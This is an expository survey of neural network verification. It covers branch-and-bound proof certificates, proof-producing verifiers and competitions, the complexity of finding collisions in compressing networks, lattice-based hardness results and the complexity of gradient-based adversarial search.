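### Branch-and-bound certificates

Verification programs build their certificates from linear inequalities. A network with two hidden units is enough to show how:

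g(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

The claim is that the output stays below 1.2 on the unit square. The two units output u and v, and a counterexample would need u + v ≥ 1.2.

A verifier first tries to settle the claim without splitting into cases. Each unit's input t lies between −1 and 1, and on this range ReLU(t) is at most (t + 1)/2, the straight line joining the endpoints of its graph. This gives u ≤ (x₁ + x₂)/2 and v ≤ (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2. These bounds add up to x₁ + ½, which can be as large as 1.5, so they are too weak to settle the claim.

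The verifier therefore picks a unit and treats its active and inactive cases separately, which tightens the bound. If the bound is still too weak in one case, the verifier splits another unit within that case. This method is called branch and bound. Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues (2019) showed in *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* that it includes several earlier verifiers as special cases. Only unstable units, whose input might have either sign in the region, need splitting (*Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes*, 2025).

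For g, splitting the first unit settles the inactive case, and splitting the second unit settles the rest. The resulting tree has three leaves:

| Leaf | Inequalities a counterexample would satisfy | Multipliers | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| First unit inactive | 1.2 ≤ v; 2v ≤ x₁ − x₂ + 1; x₁ ≤ 1; 0 ≤ x₂ | 2, 1, 1, 1 | 2.4 ≤ 2 |
| First active, second inactive | 1.2 ≤ x₁ + x₂ − 1; x₁ ≤ 1; x₂ ≤ 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 1.2 ≤ 1 |
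| Both active | 1.2 ≤ 2x₁ − 1; x₁ ≤ 1 | 1, 2 | 1.2 ≤ 1 |

At each leaf, we multiply the inequalities by the listed numbers and add them. The variables cancel and leave a false statement, so no counterexample exists there. Since the three leaves cover every case, the claim holds.

The list of multipliers is a Farkas vector. Farkas' lemma says that a system of linear inequalities Az ≤ b has no solution exactly when some vector λ with no negative entries satisfies λᵀA = 0 and λᵀb < 0. A checker verifies a leaf by testing these conditions, as *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025) sets out. Some suitable λ always has polynomial length, so a certificate can be exponentially long only if it has exponentially many leaves.

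### How many leaves a proof needs

The size of a tree proof depends on how many splits the verifier makes. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) says this number could be exponential in the number of neurons. Research on proof-producing verifiers mostly measures proof sizes and does not prove lower bounds, but a short derivation using copies of g gives a lower bound for the simplest trees.

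If a network adds the outputs of n copies of g, each with its own two inputs, the total stays below n + 0.2 because each copy is at most 1. In a proof where each leaf may use only the input bounds, the splits above it and the straight-line bounds, a copy with no splits contributes 1.5 to the leaf's bound. On branches that never make both units of a copy inactive, every copy contributes at least 1, so one unsplit copy raises the bound to at least n + 0.5, and the leaf can't close. Each of these branches must therefore split every copy, and the first split in each copy can go either way, so the tree has at least 2ⁿ leaves. For 50 copies, which have only 100 ReLUs, that is more than 10¹⁵ leaves.

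A slightly stronger proof system avoids this exponential growth. The merge rule in *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* combines bounds proved in the two cases of a split into a lemma that holds before the split. We can then use the three-leaf tree to prove "at most 1" for each copy separately and add up the lemmas, which takes about 150 leaves for 50 copies. The exponential lower bound therefore depends on the proof format. Such a lower bound for a family of networks in every proof system would prove that NP ≠ coNP.

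Other restrictions keep even the simple tree small. Suppose interval arithmetic, which passes the range of each value through the network, leaves at most log₂|I| units unstable. Then the tree needs at most |I| leaves. For the networks with one hidden layer and no positive output weights, the proof needs only one vector of multipliers, because a single linear program decides whether the network is safe. In both families a verifier can also find the answer in polynomial time, unlike in the factoring family.

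### Proofs from working verifiers

Verifiers are large programs that use floating-point arithmetic, so bugs and rounding errors can make them report an unsafe network as safe. In *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production*, Isac, Barrett and colleagues (2022) modified the verifier Marabou to output its search tree with a Farkas vector at each leaf. They knew of no earlier neural network verifier that produced proofs of safety.

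Their format uses the equations AV = 0, with a lower and upper bound for each variable. The vector w combines the rows of A into one equation whose left-hand side is negative for all values within the bounds. In one example, the combined equation is −2x₁ + 2x₂ − b₂ = 0, and the bounds are x₁ ≥ 2, x₂ ≤ 1 and b₂ ≥ 0. The left-hand side is at most −2, so the equation has no solution within the bounds.

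Proofs can also contain lemmas that tighten a bound. For example, if a ReLU's output is at most 5, so is its input, even if the previous bound on the input was 7. No linear combination of the equations can derive this new bound, so the proof states the rule it uses and includes a Farkas vector for the bound on the output. The checker traverses the tree, confirms that each split covers both cases, checks each lemma against a fixed list of rules, and tests the vector at each leaf. It doesn't need to divide, which helps keep rounding errors small.

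Isac and colleagues tested this on ACAS Xu, a set of 45 networks for aircraft collision avoidance with 300 ReLUs each. Marabou returned "safe" for 113 of 180 claims. The proofs had over 1.46 million leaves, or about 13,000 per claim, far fewer than the 2³⁰⁰ possible combinations of ReLU states. Producing proofs added 5.7% to the running time on average. The checker rejected 77 leaves across 16 claims. A separate solver with sounder arithmetic then confirmed, in under 20 seconds each, that those 77 cases had no counterexample, so the errors were in the proofs and not in the verdicts.

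Many of the lemmas are unnecessary. In *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification*, Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025) start from the leaves, trace which lemmas each Farkas vector uses, and delete the others. They then look for lemmas that a combination uses but doesn't need to stay negative. For example, if its largest possible value is −2, it can lose a lemma that contributes −1 and remain negative. The table gives the average number of proof vectors (leaves and lemmas) and the average checking time for safe claims.

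| Benchmark | Vectors before | Vectors after | Checking before (s) | Checking after (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 302,021 | 52,890 | 66.4 | 7.8 |
| Control certificates (cersyve) | 163,592 | 51,284 | 13.8 | 2.6 |
| Image classification (CORA) | 49,202 | 8,820 | 1,633 | 266 |
| Max-pooling network (MaxLeaky) | 55,343 | 34,853 | 2.7 | 1.9 |
| Robot navigation | 25,550 | 8,017 | 0.32 | 0.11 |
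| Sentence classification (SafeNLP) | 55,067 | 10,119 | 5.9 | 1.0 |

These averages cover only claims that every version of the program settled, so they leave out the largest proofs. On ACAS Xu, the original version ran out of its 16 GB of memory on 57 of the 180 claims. Deleting unused lemmas during the search prevented all these failures and raised the number of safety proofs from 82 to 107. However, 29 claims then reached the five-hour time limit.

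When a verifier produces a proof, we have to trust the program that checks the proof instead of the verifier. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) argues that this checker should itself be provably sound, and notes that the checker for the verifier Marabou is part of Marabou. Rounding is another weak point, which *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) addresses by writing certificates in exact fractions. In one example, a counterexample would need two quantities to add up to at least 7/12, but each is at most 1/4. Adding the three inequalities gives 7/12 ≤ 1/2, which is false, so no counterexample exists.

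Even an exact certificate describes the network in exact arithmetic, whereas the deployed program rounds after every operation. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) report in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* that the rounding differences are large enough to invalidate many of the safety proofs that verifiers produce. One could verify the program code instead, but the eight software verifiers they tested on 912 examples gave correct verdicts on only 11% on average, and wrong ones on 3%.

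### What verifiers reach without proofs

Verifiers that do not produce proofs handle much larger networks. Manino and colleagues say that the best verifiers can check robustness to small input changes on networks with more than a million neurons, but that going beyond a few million remains difficult. The largest network in the proof-minimisation experiments had 1,750 ReLUs, and those experiments included every competition benchmark on which the proof-producing version of Marabou scaled reasonably well.

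VNN-COMP is an annual competition that compares verifiers. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the July 2026 edition, which ranked 13 tools on 3,618 instances with 553 networks. The networks ranged from about 100 parameters to 138 million. Parameter count is a poor guide to difficulty, because a large network may have few unstable units on a tiny input region.

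The winner, α,β-CROWN, computes linear bounds quickly on graphics processors and combines them with branch and bound. But in *Critically Assessing the State of the Art in Neural Network Verification*, König, Bosman and colleagues (2024) tested complete verifiers on 79 image-classification networks and found that the leading tools often solved different instances. A huge search tree from one verifier is therefore weak evidence that every proof for that network is huge.

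In the competition, a tool that reports a violation must supply a counterexample, which the organisers run through the network, but a tool that reports safety supplies no proof. Either answer earns 10 points if correct and loses 150 if wrong. When tools disagree, the organisers count the violation as correct only if its counterexample is valid. A false report of safety can therefore pass unnoticed if no other tool finds a counterexample.

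This gap matters because some tools have weaker grounds for a "safe" verdict than others. SobolBox samples inputs and searches near the extreme outputs, and it may report safety if it finds no violation. Its developer calls these verdicts "high-confidence but unsound". The runner-up, vibecheck, was developed over two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code. A checkable proof would let users rely on a verdict without trusting the code that produced it, whether a person or an AI wrote that code.

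Earlier editions of the competition allowed counterexamples a small tolerance on all constraints, so one tool could prove a claim while another "refuted" it with an input slightly outside the region. Since 2026, the input must satisfy its constraints exactly. If the output misses its condition by no more than 10⁻⁴, the tool still gets full points, but its counterexample cannot overturn another tool's report of safety.

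### Finding the wrong step

Suppose one tool supplies a proof that a network is safe and another supplies a valid counterexample. The proof must then contain a wrong step. Finding one is a TFNP problem, because a solution always exists and can be checked quickly.

In a branch-and-bound tree, a checker can use the counterexample to find the error. It runs the network on the counterexample, records which units are active, and walks down from the root, taking the branch that matches the unit's state at each split. If that branch is missing, the split is wrong. If a lemma along the path is false for this input, the first such lemma has a faulty proof. Otherwise the walk ends at a leaf whose Farkas vector is supposed to rule out this input, so that vector is invalid.

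For the same network g, the claim that the output stays below 0.9 is false. The input (1, 0.25) gives 0.25 + 0.75 = 1 and makes both units active, so the walk ends at the third leaf. This input satisfies both inequalities there, 0.9 ≤ 2x₁ − 1 and x₁ ≤ 1. Adding non-negative multiples of true inequalities never gives a false one, so no valid Farkas vector exists. A fake vector that used x₁ ≤ 1 once instead of twice would give 0.9 ≤ x₁, in which the variable has not cancelled.

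The walk visits at most one split per ReLU, so it stays short even when a small circuit describes a tree with 2³⁰⁰ leaves. Finding the wrong step in a tree is therefore in FP. The walk is unnecessary for a proof written out in full, because a checker could test every step.

Proofs that reuse earlier results make the search harder. Isac and colleagues suggested in 2022 that a verifier could use its Farkas vectors to learn clauses, and *PICID* (2025) develops this proof-driven learning. A clause might record that units 3 and 8 cannot both be active, which lets the verifier skip that combination everywhere else. Resolution combines two clauses into a third, deriving C ∨ D from C ∨ x and D ∨ ¬x. A proof of safety by this method ends with the empty clause, which is false for every input.

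If a derived clause is false for the counterexample, so is one of the two clauses it came from. We can therefore start at the empty clause and keep moving back to a false premise until we reach a clause that came directly from a faulty Farkas vector. Every move goes to an earlier line of the proof, so the search must end, but a proof described by a circuit may have exponentially many lines. This is a local search that minimizes the line number, so the problem is in PLS.

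### Proof systems and the classes within TFNP

The connection between resolution and PLS is exact in the black-box setting. *Total Search Problems, Logic, and Proof Complexity* (Robere, 2026) explains it through the false-clause problem. Given an unsatisfiable formula, a solver looks up the values of an assignment one variable at a time and has to find a clause that the assignment makes false. One always exists because the formula is unsatisfiable. This problem is in black-box PLS exactly when the formula has a resolution refutation (a derivation of the empty clause) in which every clause is narrow, meaning that its number of literals is at most a fixed power of log n, where n is the number of variables. The solver can check whether a narrow clause is false with few lookups.

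PPAD corresponds to an algebraic proof system. Each clause is written as a polynomial equation, and these equations are multiplied and added until they give 1 = 0. Roughly, the terms that cancel in pairs become the edges of a graph. The leftover 1 is the known source, and the other ends of the paths are at false clauses. Robere notes that PPP, by contrast, matches no known standard proof system.

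These correspondences turn lower bounds on proofs into separations between classes. Sherali-Adams, a proof system that works with linear inequalities, matches PPADS, a variant of PPAD that accepts only sinks as solutions. Any low-degree Sherali-Adams refutation for the canonical PLS problem needs exponentially large coefficients, so black-box PLS is not contained in PPADS or its subclass PPAD.

Buss, Fleming and Impagliazzo found when a proof system has a matching class, and Robere gives their two conditions. First, short proofs must stay short when shallow decision trees replace the variables. Second, the system must be able to prove its own soundness, meaning that a formula with a refutation has no satisfying assignment. The corresponding search problem is the one above, which is to find the wrong step in a supposed refutation, given an assignment that satisfies the formula.

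Goldberg and Papadimitriou defined a very general search problem called Wrong Proof. A circuit takes a line number and outputs that line of a proof, along with the rule and earlier lines meant to justify it. The proof, which may have exponentially many lines, ends in a contradiction. Since the logical system is consistent, at least one line must be wrong, and the task is to find one. They proved that PPAD, PLS and PPP all reduce to this problem.

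In the pigeonhole case, for example, a circuit C has n input bits and n output bits. The proof asserts for each input that C does not map it to the all-zero string, and for each pair of inputs that C gives them different outputs. It then derives a contradiction from them by correct steps. Only the assertions can be wrong, so any wrong line identifies either an input that C maps to zero or two inputs that collide.

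## Inputs that a compressing network cannot tell apart

Two inputs collide if a network gives both the same output, and some networks need to avoid collisions. An embedding network, for example, turns each image into a list of numbers, and other software compares these lists to judge whether two images show the same thing. If two very different images get nearly the same list, the software will confuse them. Researchers call such a pair an invariance-based adversarial example. In the more familiar kind of adversarial example, a small change in the input causes a large change in the output. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) notes that an attacker could use invariance-based pairs to create false negatives or false positives in sensitive systems.

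The safety claim here is that no two allowed inputs collide. If a network compresses its input enough, some pair must collide whatever the weights are, so the search for a counterexample is total.

### Collisions that must exist

Suppose a ReLU network has n inputs, each 0 or 1, and we round its outputs to fit into fewer than n bits in total. The 2ⁿ possible input vectors share at most 2ⁿ⁻¹ rounded outputs, so at least two vectors give the same rounded output. A polynomial-size Boolean circuit can evaluate the network and round the result, so finding such a pair is in PWPP.

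The search is also PWPP-hard, because ReLU units can reproduce the gates of any Boolean circuit. When x and y are 0 or 1, ReLU(x + y − 1) computes AND and 1 − x computes NOT, and these two gates are enough to build all the others. The network's outputs are then the circuit's output bits, so rounding does not change them, and any collision in the network is a collision in the circuit. Finding collisions in rounded ReLU networks is therefore PWPP-complete, though this conclusion rests on the short derivation given here rather than on a published theorem.

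For example, the three-bit circuit that illustrated PWPP becomes a network with four ReLUs that outputs |a − b| and |b − c|. The inputs 000 and 111 still collide.

The hardness depends on the inputs being bits. If they can be any real numbers, (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) and (0.6, 0.6, 0.6) also collide in this network, and such pairs are easy to find in general. A ReLU network is affine on each of finitely many pieces, and a random point almost surely lies inside one of them. If the network has fewer outputs than inputs, we can use linear algebra to find a direction in which a small step from that point leaves the output unchanged. The two inputs are then almost identical, so the collision is harmless. Finding a collision is hard when the inputs must lie on a grid, such as images with whole-number pixel values.

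Even on a grid, a collision isn't necessarily a failure, since two photographs of the same stop sign should get similar outputs. If we require a collision between an image that shows a stop sign and one that doesn't, counting no longer guarantees a solution, so the search may not be total.

A counting argument can guarantee that the two inputs are far apart, though. Suppose a network has 300 input bits and fewer than 100 output bits, and consider only the inputs that repeat each of 100 bits three times. There are 2¹⁰⁰ of these, more than the number of possible outputs, so two different ones give the same output, and these differ in at least three places. If the network compresses by a large enough factor, a better error-correcting code than this repetition guarantees a difference in a fixed fraction of the bits. The search stays in PWPP because a circuit can apply the code before it runs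 the network.

### One unit, then one layer

A single unit with six binary inputs is enough for a collision:

f(x) = ReLU(3x₁ + 5x₂ + 6x₃ + 7x₄ + 9x₅ + 11x₆)

Each input selects a subset of the weights, and the output is their sum. There are 64 subsets but at most 42 sums, because the weights add up to 41, so some inputs must collide. For example, 101000 and 000010 collide because 3 + 6 = 9. Adding any combination of the other weights, 5, 7 and 11, to both sides also gives a collision, so this equation yields eight pairs in all. Collisions are guaranteed even though the output takes six bits to write down, as many as the input.

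If n positive whole numbers add up to less than 2ⁿ − 1, two of their subsets must have equal sums. *A Faster Algorithm for Pigeonhole Equal Sums* (2024) explains that this is because there are 2ⁿ subsets and only 2ⁿ − 1 possible sums. The weights 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 add up to 63, which is 2⁶ − 1 and so just too large for this rule to apply, and their 64 subsets all have different sums. Without the limit on the total, deciding whether two subsets with equal sums exist is NP-complete.

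The guarantee also makes the search faster. Jin, Williams and Zhang find the two subsets in about 2^(n/3) steps, compared with 2^(n/2) for the classical method. For 100 weights, that is roughly 10¹⁰ steps instead of 10¹⁵, ignoring polynomial factors.

In a layer with several outputs, a collision is a pair of input subsets that agree in every output. *Subexponential Algorithms for Total Search Problems in the Dense Pigeonhole Regime*, from October 2026, gives an algorithm for finding such a pair when the inputs far outnumber the output bits. Suppose a layer has n binary inputs, m outputs and whole-number weights of size at most Δ. Let b be the number of bits needed for one output, log₂(nΔ + 1) rounded up, and let the density δ be n/(mb). The algorithm finds an exact collision in 2^(O(mb/log δ)) steps, up to polynomial factors, for every such layer with δ above 1.

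The algorithm divides the inputs into blocks and lists W partial sums for each block. Merging two blocks gives W² sums. If two of these are equal, the algorithm has found a collision. Otherwise, it groups the sums by their remainders modulo some number and keeps W sums from the largest group. With W = 2, for instance, a merge gives four sums, and at least two of them are both even or both odd. The modulus grows at each merge until any two surviving sums must be equal.

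Brute force takes about 2^(mb) steps, and with the constants in the proof, the new method is faster only when δ is above about 16. A layer with 784 binary inputs, ten outputs and weights up to 127 has b = 17 and δ ≈ 4.6, so brute force is still the better choice there. But the new method runs in polynomial time when the outputs have at most about (log n)² bits in total. A much better dependence on δ would improve the best known algorithms for a long-studied lattice problem, so large gains are probably hard to achieve.

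These algorithms concern a single linear layer, but they also apply to deep networks, because two inputs that collide in the first layer collide in the whole network.

### Near-collisions in random layers

Layers with real-valued weights rarely have exact collisions on a grid, so we ask instead how close two outputs can be. Most of the theory concerns an m × n matrix A, with m smaller than n, whose entries are independent Gaussian random numbers. Engineers use such matrices to compress data because, by the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, they approximately preserve the distances within a fixed set of points with high probability, provided the set isn't too large.

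The lemma covers only points chosen before the matrix A. Someone who can see A can choose a non-zero vector x with Ax = 0. In *Adaptive Robustness of Hypergrid Johnson-Lindenstrauss*, Bogdanov, Rosen and colleagues (2025) ask which restrictions on x prevent this. Limiting the size of the entries is not enough alone, because x can be scaled down. Requiring whole numbers is not enough alone either, because x can be scaled up until rounding hardly matters. Finding a vector that A shrinks sharply becomes hard when the entries must be whole numbers between −B and B.

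Let z be the difference between two inputs, so that their outputs differ by Az. For a typical z with entries ±1, each coordinate of Az has size about √n. The symmetric binary perceptron problem is to find a z with entries ±1 for which every coordinate of Az has size at most κ√n, where κ is much smaller than 1. With one output, this is the number partitioning problem. If z can also have zero entries, it becomes number balancing, which *Average-Case Subset Balancing Problems* (2021) describes as the optimisation version of finding two subsets with equal sums.

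A short calculation estimates how small κ can be. For a fixed z, each coordinate of Az is within κ√n of zero with probability about 0.8κ, so the probability that all m coordinates are is about (0.8κ)^m. There are 2ⁿ choices of z, so the expected number of solutions is about 2ⁿ(0.8κ)^m, which drops below 1 when κ is around 2^(−n/m). An expected value doesn't prove that solutions exist, but *Symmetric Perceptrons, Number Partitioning and Lattices* (Vafa and Vaikuntanathan, 2025) cites proofs that they do, with high probability, for κ down to about this value.

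For a network with n inputs and m outputs, the best known efficient method finds near-collisions only down to κ of about √(m/n). With 10,000 inputs and 100 outputs, near-collisions exist down to κ ≈ 10⁻³⁰, but this method finds them only down to about 0.1.

### Every matrix or almost every matrix

The ±1 problem is not total, because a solution that exists with high probability may be missing for some matrices. With one output and the weights 1, 0 and 0, every z with entries ±1 gives an output of +1 or −1, which is not close to zero. Vafa and Vaikuntanathan write that the pigeonhole principle guarantees solutions for arbitrary weights too, but this is true only if z may contain zeros. In this example, z = (0, 1, 0) gives exactly 0.

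For the safety question, the difference between two inputs can naturally contain zeros, because the inputs can agree in some places. A counting argument then works for every weight matrix, including trained ones. Dividing the range of each output into k equal intervals, with k^m at most 2ⁿ⁻¹, gives at most 2ⁿ⁻¹ boxes, so two of the 2ⁿ binary inputs land in the same box. Their outputs differ by at most L/k in each coordinate, where L is the sum of the absolute weights for that output. For a Gaussian layer, this guarantee is weaker than the high-probability one by a factor of roughly √n, but it always holds. The search for the pair is in PWPP.

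The rounding in this argument can also be used to build hash functions. Bogdanov and colleagues proved in 2025 that a rounded Gaussian projection is a collision-resistant hash function if near-collisions are hard to find and the layer compresses enough. This construction uses an ordinary random layer instead of the careful design that collision-resistant hash functions usually require.

### Why close pairs are hard to find

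The evidence for hardness comes from lattices. A lattice is the set of all whole-number combinations of some fixed, linearly independent vectors, called a basis. Finding short vectors in a lattice seems to be hard when given only a basis of long ones, and much of modern cryptography relies on this.

Vafa and Vaikuntanathan show that a fast algorithm for near-collisions would solve such lattice problems. In outline, the reduction takes any lattice in m dimensions and draws n Gaussian vectors. If the Gaussian is wide enough, the vectors' positions within their lattice cells are almost uniform, and the coordinates of these positions form a random matrix that is almost independent of the lattice. The near-collision algorithm returns a z for which the columns of this matrix nearly cancel. Because z has whole-number entries, the same combination of the Gaussian vectors must lie close to a lattice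 point. If the basis vectors are long enough, that lattice point is shorter than they are, and repeating this produces shorter and shorter vectors.

The reduction works for every lattice, even if the near-collision algorithm succeeds on only a small fraction of random matrices. This result is much stronger than the worst-case hardness of verification, because it applies to typical matrices drawn from a simple distribution. If no efficient algorithm can approximate lattice problems to within any polynomial factor in the worst case, then none can reach κ = (m/n)^(½+ε) for any fixed ε > 0. This bound almost matches the known method. However, the proof needs n to be at least a large power of m, and Vafa and Vaikuntanathan leave open the case where n/m is constant, as it might be in a layer that reduces its input by a factor of three or ten.

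The one-output case has a similar gap. Near-collisions exist down to about 2⁻ⁿ, but the best efficient method, by Karmarkar and Karp, reaches only 2^(−Θ(log² n)). It repeatedly replaces the two largest numbers with their difference. Starting from 3, 5, 6, 7, 9 and 11, it replaces 11 and 9 with 2, then 7 and 6 with 1, and continues until only 1 is left. This is the difference between the two sides of the split 3 + 7 + 11 = 21 and 5 + 6 + 9 = 20, which is the best possible because the total is odd. Under a stronger lattice assumption, no efficient algorithm reaches 2^(−log^(3+ε) n), so the method is close to optimal.

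Allowing larger changes to the input helps only to a limited extent. For entries between −B and B, Bogdanov and colleagues estimate in the 2025 paper that solutions exist down to about (2B + 1)^(−n/m), while their algorithms reach about √(m/n)/B, up to logarithmic factors. Their lattice argument proves hardness only below about 1/(B√n), a factor of about √m below what the algorithms reach. They partly close this gap by showing that certain arrangements of several good solutions almost never occur. This rules out a class of online algorithms, which choose each entry of z after seeing only one more column, but not every efficient algorithm.

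### Four algorithms on small layers

In 2026, Bogdanov and colleagues tried four search algorithms on single layers known to contain an extremely close pair. The first takes the shortest column of the matrix, which corresponds to changing one input by 1. The second adds columns one at a time and tries to keep the running total short. The third finds a real vector that the matrix sends to zero and rounds its entries. The table shows the size of Az for layers with 100 inputs, taking the best of 100 runs for the second and third methods.

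| Outputs | Known pair | Shortest column | One column at a time | Rounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| 20 | 2.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.31 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| 30 | 3.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.36 | 0.13 | 0.22 |

None of the three methods came within a factor of 100 million of the known pair. But the known pairs are far closer than any we would expect in an ordinary random layer of this size, where 2^(−n/m) is about 0.001 for ten outputs and 0.1 for thirty. The experiment is therefore better evidence about finding an exceptional pair than about the gap in typical layers.

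The fourth algorithm, LLL, is a standard method for finding short lattice vectors, and it finds the known pair if the pair is close enough. In tests with up to 50 inputs and 10/3 times as many inputs as outputs, it failed when κ was at least 10^(−m/3), or 10⁻⁵ for 15 outputs. Bogdanov and colleagues expect rounding errors to defeat it on larger layers. Exact arithmetic would avoid those errors but take longer, so rounding is a weaker obstacle than the lattice assumptions. The researchers call the experiments preliminary, and testing four algorithms on one small layer cannot show that no better algorithm exists.

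### How far trained networks meet the conditions

To extend the hardness result from one layer to a deep network, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa need three conditions:

- The first layer is a compressing Gaussian matrix that training leaves unchanged.
- The remaining layers are bi-Lipschitz, meaning that they multiply the distance between any two points by at least α and at most β, for some positive α and β.
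- The inputs are whole numbers in a bounded range.

Because of the lower bound α, if two outputs of the network are within distance d, the corresponding outputs of the first layer are within d/α. Anyone who finds a close enough pair for the network has therefore also solved the hard problem for the first layer. This guarantee weakens with depth. Leaky ReLU, a common activation function, multiplies negative values by 0.01 instead of replacing them with zero, so each layer can shrink distances by a factor of 100.

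Digital images meet the third condition, since their pixels usually have values from 0 to 255. The other two exclude most standard networks. Training normally changes the first layer, although random-feature models keep it fixed. Ordinary ReLUs send all negative values to zero, so they are not bi-Lipschitz. A later layer that compresses is not bi-Lipschitz either, which rules out a typical classifier with ten outputs.

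A network that meets all three conditions can still learn useful embeddings. Bogdanov and colleagues trained an embedding network on Fashion-MNIST, a set of 70,000 small greyscale images of clothing. The network's fixed first layer reduces 784 pixels to 256 numbers, and a penalty during training keeps the later matrices close to distance-preserving. A linear classifier using the embeddings labelled about 89% of images correctly, compared with at most 84% for purely linear models.

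At this size, the theoretical gap is small if each pixel can change by only 1, since 2^(−n/m) is about 0.12 and √(m/n) is about 0.57. If each pixel can change by up to 255, the 2025 estimates are about 5 × 10⁻⁹ for existence and 0.002 for efficient search, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. But the lattice proof does not cover this case, because n is only about three times m.

A network that breaks these conditions is not necessarily safer. A compressing first layer has near-collisions whatever its weights, and later layers with a limited Lipschitz constant keep the outputs close. Layers that compress further or set values to zero can only add collisions. However, the evidence that these pairs are hard to find no longer applies to such a network. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa suspect their findings extend to other compressing matrices but leave this open, and no theorem covers first layers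 changed by training.

Even if a colliding pair is hard for users to find, whoever trains the network can privately know one. Detecting that knowledge is a different problem from checking that a given pair collides.

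## Local optima reached by gradient attacks

Following a gradient is a quicker way to look for a counterexample than running a complete verifier. The attacker chooses an objective, such as the score for "speed limit" minus the score for "stop", and computes its gradient, which gives the direction in which the objective rises fastest. The attack starts at an allowed input, takes a small step in that direction, moves to the nearest allowed input if the step left the allowed region, and repeats until further steps no longer increase the objective.

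Searching for a counterexample is easily confused with searching for a local maximum. A counterexample is an input where the objective exceeds the threshold, so a safe network has none. A local maximum is an input where no small allowed change raises the objective. At least one always exists on a closed, bounded region, because a continuous function has a highest point there.

### A network with two peaks

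The following network has one input x, between 0 and 8:

f(x) = ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − 2) + 2·ReLU(x − 3) − 2·ReLU(x − 6)

The network's output rises from 0 to 2 at x = 2, falls to 1 at x = 3, rises to 4 at x = 6, and falls to 2 at x = 8. The claim "output at most 3" is false, since every x between 5 and 7 is a counterexample. But an attack that starts anywhere below 3 climbs to x = 2 and stops there with an output of 2.

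If we delete the last two units, the output never exceeds 2 and the claim becomes true. The two networks agree on every input up to 3, so the attack that stops at x = 2 runs identically on both. A local maximum above the threshold is a counterexample, but we can't infer anything about the rest of the region from one below it.

Restarting from random inputs helps here, because five-eighths of the region leads to the higher peak. It helps much less when there are many inputs. Suppose a network adds up 30 copies of f, each with its own input, and the claim is that the total is at most 119. The maximum is 120, but any local maximum with at least one copy on the lower peak gives at most 118. A random start leads to a counterexample with probability (5/8)³⁰, or about one in 1.3 million.

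A local maximum does settle the claim for the concave networks described earlier, because every local maximum of a concave function is also a global maximum.

### Flipping one input at a time

If the inputs are bits, an attack can keep flipping single bits as long as each flip raises the output. Finding an input where no single flip raises it is a PLS problem. The classic neural example is the Hopfield network, the network with states +1 and −1 described earlier. Its energy is usually defined as the negative of the total that rises with each flip.

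Flipping an unstable node raises the total by 2|h|, where h is the weighted sum of its neighbours' states plus its threshold. The terms of the total that involve this node add up to its state times h, which is −|h| before the flip and +|h| after it.

The guarantee that flipping ends depends on each link having the same weight in both directions. If node A is stable only when it matches node B, and B is stable only when it differs from A, no configuration is stable. Yannakakis also points out that the nodes must flip one at a time. If two nodes joined by a weight of −1 both start at +1 and flip together, they move to −1, then back to +1, and so on forever.

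The number of flips depends on the size of the weights. If the weights are whole numbers and the thresholds are zero, each flip raises the total by at least 2. The total lies between −W and W, where W is the sum of the absolute weights, so there are at most W flips. A network of 100 nodes with weights of ±1 has at most 4,950 links, so it settles within 4,950 flips. A run can be exponentially long only if some weights are exponentially large, but a weight of 2⁶⁰ takes only about 60 bits to write.

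Finding a stable configuration of a Hopfield network is PLS-complete even when all thresholds are zero and all weights are negative. A short derivation extends this result to attacks on ReLU networks. Each weight has the form −c with c > 0, and the inputs 1 and 0 represent the states +1 and −1. A ReLU network with one hidden layer can then compute the sum of c·|xᵢ − xⱼ| over all links. The Hopfield total is twice this output minus a constant, so the stable configurations are exactly the 0/1 inputs where no single flip increases the output. Finding such an input is therefore PLS-complete for ReLU networks with one hidden layer. Each of these inputs is also a local maximum when the inputs can take any value from 0 to 1, because moving several inputs slightly never gains more than the sum of the gains from moving each one alone.

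Yannakakis reports that finding a stable configuration that the flipping process can reach from a given start is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. It contains NP and probably much more.

### Gradient descent at high and low precision

For smooth functions, whose gradients change gradually, Fearnley and colleagues identified the exact complexity of finding a point where gradient descent stops. Descent minimises a function f, so for an attacker f is the objective with its sign reversed. An instance consists of circuits for f and its gradient, a bounded region, a step size η and a tolerance ε. Each step replaces x with

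x′ = Π(x − η∇f(x)),

where Π maps a point to the nearest point in the region. There are two natural stopping rules. One stops when the step lowers f by at most ε, and the other when x′ is within ε of x. The first makes the problem a local search, as in PLS. The second makes it a search for an approximate fixed point, as in PPAD.

A third version of the problem is to find a KKT (Karush-Kuhn-Tucker) point, where either the gradient is zero or the region's boundary blocks every move that would lower f to first order. For f(x) = x on the interval from 0 to 1, the gradient is never zero, but x = 0 is a KKT point. All three versions are complete for PPAD ∩ PLS, even on the unit square. Gradient descent is a kind of continuous local search, so this result also proves that CLS equals PPAD ∩ PLS, which most researchers had not expected.

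The hardness proof builds a function on the square from an End-of-Line graph and a PLS instance. Each vertex becomes a small square on the diagonal, and each edge becomes a path between two of these small squares. The function falls along edges to higher-numbered vertices and rises along edges to lower-numbered ones. KKT points then appear at the ends of paths, as intended, but also at vertices where a falling path meets a rising one. Fearnley and colleagues hide each unwanted point in a labyrinth that encodes the PLS instance, so finding the point solves that instance. Every approximate KKT point therefore gives a solution to one problem or the other.

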